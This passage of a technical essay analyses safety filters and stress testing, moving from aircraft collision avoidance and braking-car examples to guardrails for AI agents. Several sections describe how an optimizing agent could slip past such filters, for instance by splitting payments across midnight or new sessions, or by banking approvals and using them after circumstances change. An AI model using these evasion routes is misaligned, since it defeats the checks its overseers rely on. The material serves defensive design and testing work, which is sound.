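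In other cases a pilot first moved sharply against the advisory, or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases extremely rare in practice. They added that the model overstates the probability of sudden manoeuvres because the simulator left out the effect of the traffic warnings that the real system gives pilots before the first advisory.

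The most useful finding involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. When only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, it stays level while the others go around it. Here all three did, so they received the same vertical advisory and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of this fault, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

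The probability model helped distinguish this failure from much less likely ones. Under the model, this failure had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, several billion times higher than the 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. A density is not a probability, so neither figure measures how often the event will happen. The comparison also leaves out how likely the starting positions were. In one of the later tests, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions that led to the failure.

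### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A new safety system can be better overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. Differential stress testing searches for those cases. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old. The reward rises if the new system fails and falls if the old one does. When a run ends without a failure, near misses affect the reward in the same way. The reward also includes the log-probabilities from both simulators, so the search still favours likely cases.

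Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs, from 10 encounters, in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. When they swapped the roles, they found 39 runs, from 22 encounters, in which only TCAS failed.

Comparing the number of encounters is better than comparing the number of runs, because runs from the same encounter are often alike. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the evidence for ACAS X is modest. Lee and colleagues cite much stronger evidence from ordinary simulation. In almost six million simulated encounters, near-collisions occurred about once in 5,700 encounters with ACAS X and once in 4,600 with TCAS.

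The differential search was better at showing the drawbacks of the improvement. ACAS X often alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were each moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no advisory, and they passed safely. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened the advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together and caused a near-collision.

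TCAS had the opposite problem with some reversals. In one head-on encounter, its advisories were out of sync with the pilots' delayed responses, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier, kept to them, and avoided the near-collision.

A team updating a tool-call filter could run the same kind of search for sequences of calls that cause harm only under the new version, but the team would need to change how the search treats probability.

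### When the disturbance is a choice

AST assumes that each disturbance has a known probability. This is reasonable for wind, sensor errors and pilots' reaction times, because engineers can measure how often each value occurs and none of them depends on what would make the filter fail. It was also reasonable for the pilots' maneuvers in the ACAS X tests. Airline pilots don't want to collide, so past radar records are a fair guide to what they will do.

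An optimizing proposer breaks this assumption because it chooses actions to raise its score rather than drawing them at random. If it discovers that a strange action raises its score, it will take that action every time, however rare it was in earlier logs. A pilot who wanted a collision would make exactly the sudden manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues could disregard. The probabilities can also change abruptly without a deliberate attacker, as they did when Vaid's agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

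The remedy is to weight the environment's events by their probability and leave the proposer's choices unweighted. In the earlier notation, where a negative ρ(H, trace) means harm, AST applied to both proposals *p*ₜ and events *e*ₜ would

maximise Σₜ [log Pr(*p*ₜ | *s*ₜ) + log Pr(*e*ₜ | *s*ₜ)], subject to ρ(H, trace) < 0.

For an optimizing proposer, the first term has to go:

maximise Σₜ log Pr(*e*ₜ | *s*ₜ), subject to ρ(H, trace) < 0,

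where the search still chooses both the proposals and the events.

Take an office assistant whose filter compares each payment with the account's recorded balance, which the bank updates. The account holds $1,500 and must not become overdrawn. There are two ways for this to happen:

- **Burst:** the assistant makes five payments of $400 within a minute, while the bank's update is a minute late. The filter compares all five with the old balance and accepts them.
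- **Outage:** the rent goes out in the morning, the bank's updates fail all day, and the assistant makes one ordinary payment that the account can no longer cover.

| | Burst | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| How often a cooperative assistant makes these proposals | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 2 |
| Probability of the environment events | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Both multiplied together | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
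| Events only | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |

With both terms, the outage looks ten times more likely than the burst, so a developer would fix the outage first. But with an optimizing proposer, the burst is 500 times more likely than the outage. If the account was topped up each morning, an assistant that sent the five payments every day would have about a 63% chance of overdrawing it at least once in 100 days. An assistant that could detect a late update and wait for one before sending the payments would overdraw it much more often. The one-in-100 daily chance is therefore a lower limit on the worst proposer's chance of causing an overdraft.

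Some environment events are also choices. An outsider who writes an email to manipulate the assistant doesn't choose its contents at random, so those contents belong with the unweighted proposals. The tester has to limit them to what an outsider can send.

### What the unweighted search costs

Probabilities save a great deal of work because the search can use them to skip unlikely actions. Suppose an agent has 12 tools and, whatever the situation, a cooperative agent uses one of the same three 99% of the time. Over eight steps, those three tools make 6,561 possible sequences, which account for 92% of the cooperative agent's runs. All 12 tools make about 430 million sequences, before counting different recipients or amounts. A simulated office that handles 100 trials a second would run the first set in about a minute and the second in about 50 days.

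The filter can reduce this number. If a rejected call changes nothing, the search can abandon that branch immediately. A filter that rejected half the tools at every step would leave about 1.7 million sequences, or less than five hours of trials. The search can't skip these branches if rejections affect later steps, for example because the filter locks the agent out after three of them.

The tester can also use the agent's logs to decide which proposals to try first, as long as the logs don't affect the ranking of the failures found. Random seeds are less suitable for choosing proposals. They reproduce draws from a probability model, so a search that controls only the seeds will almost never reach a proposal with a probability near zero under that model. Seeds can still control the wind and the bank's delays, but the search should choose the proposals directly.

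### Later uses

Engineers have since applied AST to more realistic systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cut in ahead of the truck while the search added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random simulations, but after 1,000 training runs, AST caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 test runs.

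But these were not the likeliest crashes. A rival method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error patterns found so far, caused crashes in only 3.1% of its 300 runs, but those crashes were likelier, with an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. Warner and colleagues observe that AST tends to find one pattern and repeat it. AST was also sensitive to its learning rate. In a preliminary test, 96% of runs ended in a crash with a rate of 0.0003, but only 3% did with 0.001. A developer who had tried only the second rate might have thought the truck much safer.

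The researchers also had no measured probabilities for the truck's sensor errors, so they used a distribution meant to be at least as bad as that of any sensor meeting the safety requirements. This is sensible when measurements are expensive, but the resulting log-probabilities describe the requirements rather than a particular truck.

Tests of ship navigation have relied even less on known probabilities. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) used a search to steer two ships towards a third that had a collision-avoidance system. The reward favoured courses that would intercept the third ship, and an assumed distribution penalised abrupt turns. The search caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. The system under test was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship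 at a time, so the number of collisions is not surprising. Because the other two ships were adversaries, the test was closer to a worst-case search with a limit on implausible steering than to a search for the most likely failure.

Two studies have applied the method to language models. One of them, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used the tested model's probabilities to search for likely text that leads it to produce unsafe content. It reported a success rate 5.1 times higher than earlier methods, with text 2.1 times as likely. The probabilities are an exact measure of how likely the model is to write a given text, but they don't measure how likely a hostile user is to type it.

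Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested small language models as drivers on a simulated highway. They froze the simulation at one moment and used tree search to vary what the model was told. The search could remove a sensor, add noise, reorder the details or change the instructions, which gave 240 possible settings. They collected five decisions from the model for each setting, and in one version the reward was how much those decisions disagreed.

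Searching about a quarter of the settings gave nearly the same results as searching all of them. In both cases, the models gave more than two different answers in roughly 45% of the settings visited. In the full search, the rate ranged from about 24% for Qwen to 60% for Llama.

The reward had no probability term, so it did not penalize losing every sensor but one any more than a small change of wording. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures. Their search also tested the planner with no filter behind it. With a filter in place, the settings that made the planner erratic would be a good source of unusual proposals, but an erratic planner does not optimize for proposals that the filter wrongly accepts.

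## Actions that pass the check and leave no safe action later

In one of the simulated near-collisions, ACAS X's advice to climb had become dangerous by the time the pilot obeyed it. This was a temporal gap, in which an action is acceptable when checked but leads to a violation later.

Let C be the set of states that satisfy the specification at this moment, which Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set. Let K be the states in C from which some way of choosing actions keeps the system in C forever, whatever permitted events occur. Control theorists call K the viability kernel. A filter has a temporal gap if, in a state in K, it accepts an action that can take the system to a state in C but outside K. That state still satisfies the specification, but no later verdict can guarantee that the system will continue to satisfy it.

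K is the largest control-invariant set inside C. A set is control invariant if some controller, using only physically available actions, keeps every run that starts in the set inside it forever. A filter can use a smaller control-invariant set than K, but it will then produce more false blocks.

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as speed, commands sent but not yet in effect, and the age of an approval. If the filter's record leaves one of these out, the filter may be unable to distinguish a recoverable situation from an unrecoverable one.

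### A car, a wall and a check every tenth of a second

A car is driving towards a wall at a speed *v* of 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres. The specification requires the distance to the wall, *d*, to stay above zero.

A filter that checks only the current position accepts every command as long as *d*, the distance to the wall, is positive. At 30 metres it still accepts full throttle, even though a car that started braking there would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

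Suppose an engineer notices this and allows acceleration only when the car is farther from the wall than its current stopping distance. The filter is still wrong, because it checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. In that tenth of a second the car covers

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres

and reaches 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/10 = 41.209 metres, so the car needs about 43.2 metres in all. At 42 metres the repaired filter accepts full throttle. At the next check the car is just under 40 metres from the wall and needs 41.2, so it will hit the wall at 3.5 m/s or more, whatever the filter does.

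The fatal band is 3.2 metres wide, and the car crosses it in 0.16 seconds. A driver who always starts braking at 80 metres would never reveal the mistake, but a learning program rewarded for arriving early has an incentive to stay on the throttle until the filter stops it.

### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture closes this gap by checking the next state rather than the present one. In the earlier notation, the filter predicts *s*′ = W(*s*, *p*), the state the proposal would lead to. If *s*′ lies in a chosen set S, the filter executes *p*. Otherwise it executes the backup controller's action. S must lie inside C, and from any state in S, the backup must keep the system in S. A system that starts in S then stays there, because the filter only executes proposals that lead to a state in S, and the backup's actions also keep the system in S.

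For the car, S is the set of states with *d* ≥ *v*²/10, and the backup is full braking. This gives the 43.2-metre limit for full throttle at 20 m/s and a 42-metre limit for holding that speed.

S is easy to write down for the car, whose state is two numbers, but may be impossible to write down for an aircraft whose state is 16. Instead of using S, the filter can simulate the backup from *s*′ and accept the proposal if the simulated path stays in C and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend, and that a simulation checks only a finite number of instants, so the real path could leave C between them.

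Both versions assume the backup works as modelled. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and the car coasts in the meantime, it needs 49.3 metres rather than 43.2. If the brakes act at once but a wet road limits them to 4 m/s², it needs 53.5 metres. A filter that assumes dry roads and instant brakes accepts fatal commands in either case.

A backup may also work only under some conditions. Auto GCAS must not start its recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air is too high. These lock-outs prevent the manoeuvre from making things worse, but they also allow a pilot to fly into a state with no backup. The proof for Simplex would require S to exclude such states, so the filter would have to stop the aircraft from slowing down that far. Auto GCAS only has to tell the pilot that the speed is too low for a recovery.

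### Keeping a checked way out

Proving in advance that a backup controller always works can be harder than building it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. Its filter always stores a list of commands that it has already checked and found to be permanently safe, meaning that the system never leaves C if it executes the list and then repeats the last command forever.

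At each step, the proposer suggests a command. An untrusted backup planner then builds a complete list of commands that starts with that suggestion, and the filter checks the list by simulation. If the list is permanently safe, the filter replaces the old list with it and executes its first command. If the list fails the check, or the check takes too long, the filter executes the next command from the old list.

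The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a permanently safe list of commands, the filter replaces a safe list only with another safe one, and what remains of a safe list after its first command is still safe. The proof doesn't depend on the proposer or the planner, so safety holds however bad they are. A poor planner does reduce performance, because the filter rejects good proposals for which the planner found no safe continuation.

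Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and each flew towards the opposite side. The planner was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft when the networks controlled avoidance directly, and when the filter checked their plans against a minimum separation of 1,500 feet.

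| Aircraft | Networks alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, and the filter allowed much straighter flights. With 15 aircraft, the margin was half a foot, which is enough in a simulation where the filter's model and the simulated world are the same program, but real aircraft would need a buffer for wind and sensor error. The team tested the effect of uncertainty on a simpler system of seven robots. The region each robot might occupy grew at every step, because a stored list of commands can't react to a disturbance.

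Computing time is another limit. On the team's laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, simulating 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about eight seconds, but the filter has to decide every two seconds. The time-out keeps the aircraft safe, but they would spend much of the flight following stored plans.

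The stored plan must also end in a state where the system can stay safe. For a car, that can be a stop. For the aircraft, the filter required that the wings be nearly level and that the distance between every pair had been growing for several seconds, on the reasoning that aircraft flying straight from there will keep separating. This method can't be used for a system that has no such state.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

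Barrier functions intervene earlier and more gently. The designer chooses a function *h*(*s*) that is positive or zero exactly in the states the filter should keep to. The filter then permits an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If the condition holds at every instant, *h* can approach zero but never cross it.

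For the car, a suitable choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance left over after an emergency stop. The distance *d* changes at the rate −*v*, and *v*²/10 changes at the rate *v* × *a*/5, where *a* is the acceleration. The condition therefore becomes

*a* ≤ 5(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
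|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² (full throttle) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (steady speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The method requires that some available action always satisfies the condition. Here, full braking does because it keeps *h* constant. The designer also has to choose an *h* that the action can influence directly. If *h* were the distance *d*, its rate of change would be −*v* whatever the driver did at that instant, so the condition would not restrict the acceleration. Extensions of the method handle such cases by also constraining higher derivatives.

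The condition applies at a single instant, but a computer checks at intervals and holds each command until the next check. If α is 20 per second, the formula permits full throttle at 41.6 metres from the wall. After holding that command for a tenth of a second, the car is 39.6 metres from the wall but needs 41.2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s. The same α would be safe with continuous checking. A tester should therefore run the filter at its real checking rate and concentrate on proposals that change just after a check.

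Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as its own margin *m*. It then mixes the pilot's command *p* with the backup's command *b*:

*a* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*b*, where λ = e^(−β*m*) if *m* is positive and 1 otherwise.

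Far from danger, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. When β*m* is 0.7, the pilot and the backup each have about half the control. At the edge of the safe set, the backup has full control.

In September 2024, the team completed 14 test points over five flights, with pilots who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g, which the filter enforced by capping the command at 4 g. In the team's model, the force on the aircraft approaches the commanded value without overshooting, so the cap should have kept the aircraft within the limit, but the real aircraft overshot by fractions of a g.

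Singletary and colleagues count all 14 points as successes, which is fair for a limit meant to protect the pilot's comfort. But the overshoot is a counterexample under the exact specification "never above 4 g", and it would matter if the wings bent at 4 g. The pilots' attempts were planned in advance, so they tested the filter much harder than ordinary flying would, but they were not a search.

### When constraints conflict

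A filter may be able to satisfy either of two constraints alone but not both together. An aircraft turning at constant height with a bank angle φ experiences a load of 1/cos φ g, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 5.8 g at 80. Under a 4 g limit, it cannot hold its height in a turn steeper than about 75 degrees. If a pilot banks further than that just above the altitude floor, the filter may be unable to satisfy both limits until the wings have rolled back. To prevent this, the filter has to restrict the bank angle while the aircraft still has height to spare.

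The overlap of two control-invariant sets need not be control invariant, because an action that keeps the system in one set may take it out of the other. When no action satisfies both constraints, a barrier filter's optimization problem has no solution, and Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller for that case. They also describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If a ground collision and a boundary crossing were both imminent, it might avoid the ground and cross the boundary. This is probably the right choice, but an optimizing proposer whose objective favored crossing the boundary could do so by diving at the ground.

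### Hidden states that grow

A filter can maintain its constraint perfectly while something it doesn't monitor gets out of control. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show this with a system of three numbers. The first, *x*₁, changes at the rate *x*₂, and the controller sets the rate at which *x*₂ changes. The third changes at the rate

3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *c* *x*₃,

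where *c* is a constant. The constraint is that *x*₁ must never be negative, and a barrier filter enforces it.

Without the filter, the controller brought all three numbers to rest for both *c* = −1 and *c* = 1. With the filter, it still did so for *c* = −1, but for *c* = 1, *x*₃ grew without limit, even though *x*₁ stayed non-negative as required.

The barrier condition causes this by keeping both *x*₁ and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ non-negative, the second of which stops *x*₁ from falling too fast. Their sum, 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, is therefore never negative. If *c* is 1 and *x*₃ is positive, *x*₃ then grows at a rate of at least *x*₃, and no action the filter allows can reduce it. A value of 1 grows to at least 22,000 in ten units of time. The controller had been limiting *x*₃ with exactly the movements that the filter now blocked.

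Choi and colleagues give a condition that rules this out, which they call a minimum phase condition. Roughly, the unmonitored part of the system must be able to settle while the constraint holds. In a linear system with a single control input, it must settle on its own, while in other systems the controller may have to help. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a simple filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. A controller designed to steady both the pole and the cart kept the whole system bounded, but only when the barrier constant was large enough (10 worked and 2 did not).

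If an office's payment filter prevents overdrafts by rejecting payments, the balance stays positive while unpaid bills and late fees accumulate. A tester who scores only the balance will miss this harm, so the harm specification should also cover the quantities that the filter's refusals affect.

### Recovering an F-16 from a dive

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) provides a simulated F-16 that researchers can use to test a recovery system. The simulation has 16 variables, including position, speed, orientation, rates of rotation and engine lag. Its recovery logic imitates a simplified version of Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up but shares no code with it. The manoeuvre starts after a short delay, and the aircraft pulls up at 5 g until its nose is above the horizon. The main specification is that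 the aircraft's altitude never falls below zero.

In the standard case, the aircraft starts at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon and its wings banked at 45 degrees. It is losing about 514 feet every second, so it would hit the ground in seven seconds if nothing changed. It loses another 50 feet for every tenth of a second spent on the delay or the roll. Other cases start with the nose anywhere from 72 to 108 degrees down, including dives past vertical. Some move the aircraft's centre of gravity or change its aerodynamic coefficients by 40% or more, since these depend on what it is carrying.

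These cases test the backup but not the decision to use it, because the recovery begins at the start of the simulation. A failure shows that the manoeuvre can't save the aircraft from its starting state, but not that a filter would have let it reach that state. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest computing the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states as a further challenge, because a filter could use that boundary to decide when to intervene. The falsification competition uses the same F-16 model, and Khandait and colleagues list runs of 15 seconds for it.

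To find a temporal gap, the search should control the pilot's commands before the recovery begins and leave the switching rule in place. It would also benefit from a better score than current altitude, which is a poor measure of danger in a steep dive. After each accepted command, the tester can simulate the recovery from the new state and use the lowest altitude along that path as the score. If this altitude is negative, the filter has accepted a command from which its only recovery manoeuvre can't save the aircraft, though a different manoeuvre might have. The search can detect this several seconds before the crash.

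### What carries over to AI agents

An office assistant can reach an unrecoverable state through commitments rather than physical momentum. For example, a payment clears two days after it is sent, a deadline passes, or a deleted file cannot be restored. The same definition of a temporal gap applies, but the remedies need a model W that predicts what an action will do, and there are no equations for predicting how a customer will react to an email.

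Parts of an agent's world do follow exact rules. In the earlier example, a payment overdraws an account because the rent goes out first. A filter can prevent this by applying the stopping-distance rule to money, using the balance minus all scheduled payments as its margin. If the account holds $1,500, the rent is $1,200 and the payment is $400, the margin would be −$100, so the filter rejects the payment. This works as long as the filter has a record of every commitment, but it would miss an unrecorded direct debit.

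The idea behind Black-Box Simplex can also be applied to deletions and emails. Before accepting a deletion, the filter can check that a backup exists and that restoring it works. A sent email can't be recalled, but the filter can hold it for ten minutes before sending so that it can still be cancelled.

An approval can become outdated while an action is on hold. Suppose a user approves the deletion of a folder of old drafts in the morning. At noon a colleague moves a signed contract into it, and at three the assistant deletes the folder. The filter allows the deletion because the approval is on record. An optimizing proposer could exploit this by collecting approvals while they are harmless and using them after circumstances change. The filter should therefore tie each approval to the folder's exact contents, give it a time limit, and check both at the moment of deletion. If the check and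 the deletion are separate operations, the folder can still change in the short gap between them.

### Guardrails that learn to look ahead

Where no equations exist, researchers have tried to learn the prediction instead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard for agents that read and write text. It estimates, for each proposed action, how close the agent will ever come to failure if it does its best to stay safe afterwards:

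V(*z*) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(*s*ₜ)],

where *z* is the agent's text-based picture of the situation and ℓ is the distance to failure, such as the money left in a budget. A positive V means that a safe continuation exists. The guardrail also learns that continuation and switches to it when the estimate for a proposed action is too low. ReGuard is a small language model, fine-tuned by trial and error in a simulator, and not a set of explicit rules.

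In one test, a shopping task, the agent had to get a cart below $50 and could remove at most five items. Temporal gaps occur in this task even though nothing in it moves. For example, a cart might be $30 over budget with two removals left, and contain items priced at $20 and $12 and several at $5. Removing a $5 item brings the total closer to the budget but leaves the cart $25 over, and the one remaining removal can take off at most $20. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without this training, and eight carts are too few to show which method is better.

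In the driving tests, which are more informative, the agent steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles by choosing from a short list of commands. When ReGuard's recovery policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A version with direct access to the true positions reached it safely in 85.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues also built a monitor that had learned only whether the next step would cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Using the policy as a backup barely improved the monitor's success rate. The monitor usually switched to the policy too late because it checked the next state instead of whether the vehicle could still be saved.

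ReGuard reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. It identified only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail and accepted the other 44% as safe. Each action it wrongly accepted is a temporal gap relative to that recovery policy, so a search for such actions would have many to find. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is unavailable for many of the things agents do.

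Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model with no special training predicts the consequences of each action. Four models acted as agents in two benchmarks, one with digital workflows and one with household tasks for a simulated robot. The study compared three settings. The first had no predictions. In the second, the agent could ask for a prediction and could ignore it. In the third, every eligible action needed a favourable prediction to go ahead, and the agent had to revise any action that the guardrail blocked.

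| Agent | Workflow safety score: none | Optional | Enforced | Household tasks done safely: none | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

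Enforced predictions raised all four agents' safety scores on the workflows, which are scored from 0 to 100, so the title's "not always" is accurate. But they increased the share of household tasks done safely for only one agent. On the workflows, enforcing predictions also took 6.3 times as many tokens, and GLM's task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Optional predictions helped little, partly because agents often didn't request them. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks.

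Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that several missed many more risks beyond the first step than at the first step. These later risks are the most important ones to predict for detecting temporal gaps. The weakness did not show in overall accuracy, because most steps are harmless and a model that predicts "no risk" is usually right.

Some of the safety gain didn't depend on the predictions being true. When the researchers replaced Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, its workflow safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail's safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

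The researchers also tried executing each candidate action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and checking the actual result instead of a predicted one. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. The sandbox's checks may have missed some kinds of harm. But even a perfect report of the next state doesn't show whether a safe action will remain after it, just as knowing the car's exact position a tenth of a second from now doesn't show whether it can still avoid a crash. For actions that can be undone, a more useful test would be to execute the action in the sandbox, run the undo procedure, and accept the action only if the original state comes back.

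## Permitted actions that combine into a violation

Running an action in a sandbox and then undoing it tests only that action, so it can miss harms caused by a combination of actions that would each pass. For example, if an office assistant is allowed to read the salary list and to email a supplier, an email it writes after reading the list could disclose the salaries.

Such a combination is a compositional gap, and it can arise in three places:

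- **Across steps:** one agent's permitted actions add up to a violation. The filter needs a better memory.
- **Across agents:** several agents each keep within their own limits and together exceed a common one. Their filters need to share a record or divide the limit.
- **Across filters:** each filter enforces its own rule correctly, and the harm occurs anyway because of how the filters interact or what none of them checks. The designer has to work out what each filter relies on the others to do.

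### Twenty payments of £900

Suppose a company's filter blocks any payment above £1,000. The company's assistant makes twenty payments of £900, the filter accepts them all, and £18,000 leaves the account. Because the filter is deterministic, if it accepts the first £900 payment it will also accept the other nineteen, unless each payment changes the record the filter checks.

The company therefore adds a daily limit of £5,000, with a running total that resets at midnight. The filter now accepts five payments of £900 and blocks the sixth. But if the assistant makes five payments at 23:50 and five more at 00:10, it sends £9,000 in twenty minutes. The timing doesn't need to be that precise, since five payments on Monday afternoon and five on Tuesday morning also send £9,000 within 24 hours.

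Whether this is a gap depends on the harm specification. If the company only cares about calendar days, the filter is correct. If it wants to lose no more than £5,000 in any 24 hours, it needs a sliding total. The filter then accepts a payment of amount *p* at time *t* only if

*p* + (all payments accepted in the 24 hours before *t*) ≤ £5,000.

This closes the gap because when the filter checks the last payment in any 24-hour period, its sum includes every earlier payment in that period, so the total cannot exceed £5,000. Twenty payments of £900 now take at least three days, whereas the midnight reset allowed them in little more than two. If £18,000 in three days is also too much, the company needs a second limit over a longer period.

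The sliding total requires more memory, because the filter has to store the time and amount of every recent payment instead of a single number. The filter also has to count each payment as soon as it accepts it. Otherwise, it would let through a burst of payments when the bank's update is late, as in the earlier overdraft example.

Filters for AI agents often reset their counts when a new session starts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a filter called ContrAgent that can limit cumulative quantities, such as the number of calls to a tool, over a session. Each session has its own counters, so an agent that can open a new session gets a new allowance unless the developer carries the totals over.

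A search can find such gaps if the harm specification is defined on the total. In this example, robustness is £5,000 minus the largest amount paid in any 24 hours. An assistant that pays out £600 each day never scores below £3,800, while the ten payments around midnight score −£4,000. The search can reach this violation only if the simulation runs past midnight and past the end of a session.

### What a filter can enforce by blocking

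A filter that remembers earlier steps can catch many violations that span several steps, but there are some rules it cannot enforce however much it remembers. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety specifications, which are rules whose violations no later step can repair.

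The proof depends on the information available to the monitor. It observes a single run, so the rule must be a condition that each run meets or breaks by itself. It can't observe future steps, so it has to stop a run that currently breaks the rule, even if the next step would have corrected the violation. And it has to stop a bad run after a finite number of steps. Together, these conditions define a safety specification. The result also applies to filters that reject a step and let the agent try another, because Schneider shows that this option doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

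One of Schneider's example rules would protect the salary list by forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, stored in a single bit, to record whether the program has read a file. It permits everything before the first read and everything except sending afterwards. This works only if the code recognises every way of reading and sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. An office assistant can send data by email, but also through a calendar invitation or a shared document.

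A monitor still can't enforce some safety specifications. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, halting would enforce it. Similarly, a filter on an office assistant can't enforce a rule that customers must receive refunds within 14 days, because blocking other actions doesn't send the refund.

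### What holding and inserting actions adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied what a monitor can do if it can also hold back actions and insert its own. They require that the monitor's output always obeys the rule, and that the monitor leaves unchanged any run that already obeys it.

Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the company's ledger, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A payment without an entry breaks the rule, but a later entry repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety specification. A filter that can only accept or block must either accept the payment, though the entry may never come, or block it and perhaps stop a run that would have followed the rule. A filter that can edit reports to the agent that the payment has gone through, but holds it until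 the agent writes the entry, then releases both together. If the agent never writes the entry, the filter never releases the payment.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce a class of rules that they call infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it is in order at infinitely many moments. The ledger rule qualifies, because a good run keeps returning to a state in which every payment has its entry. So does every safety specification. (The proof also requires that a program can decide whether a finite run obeys the rule, and that doing nothing obeys it.)

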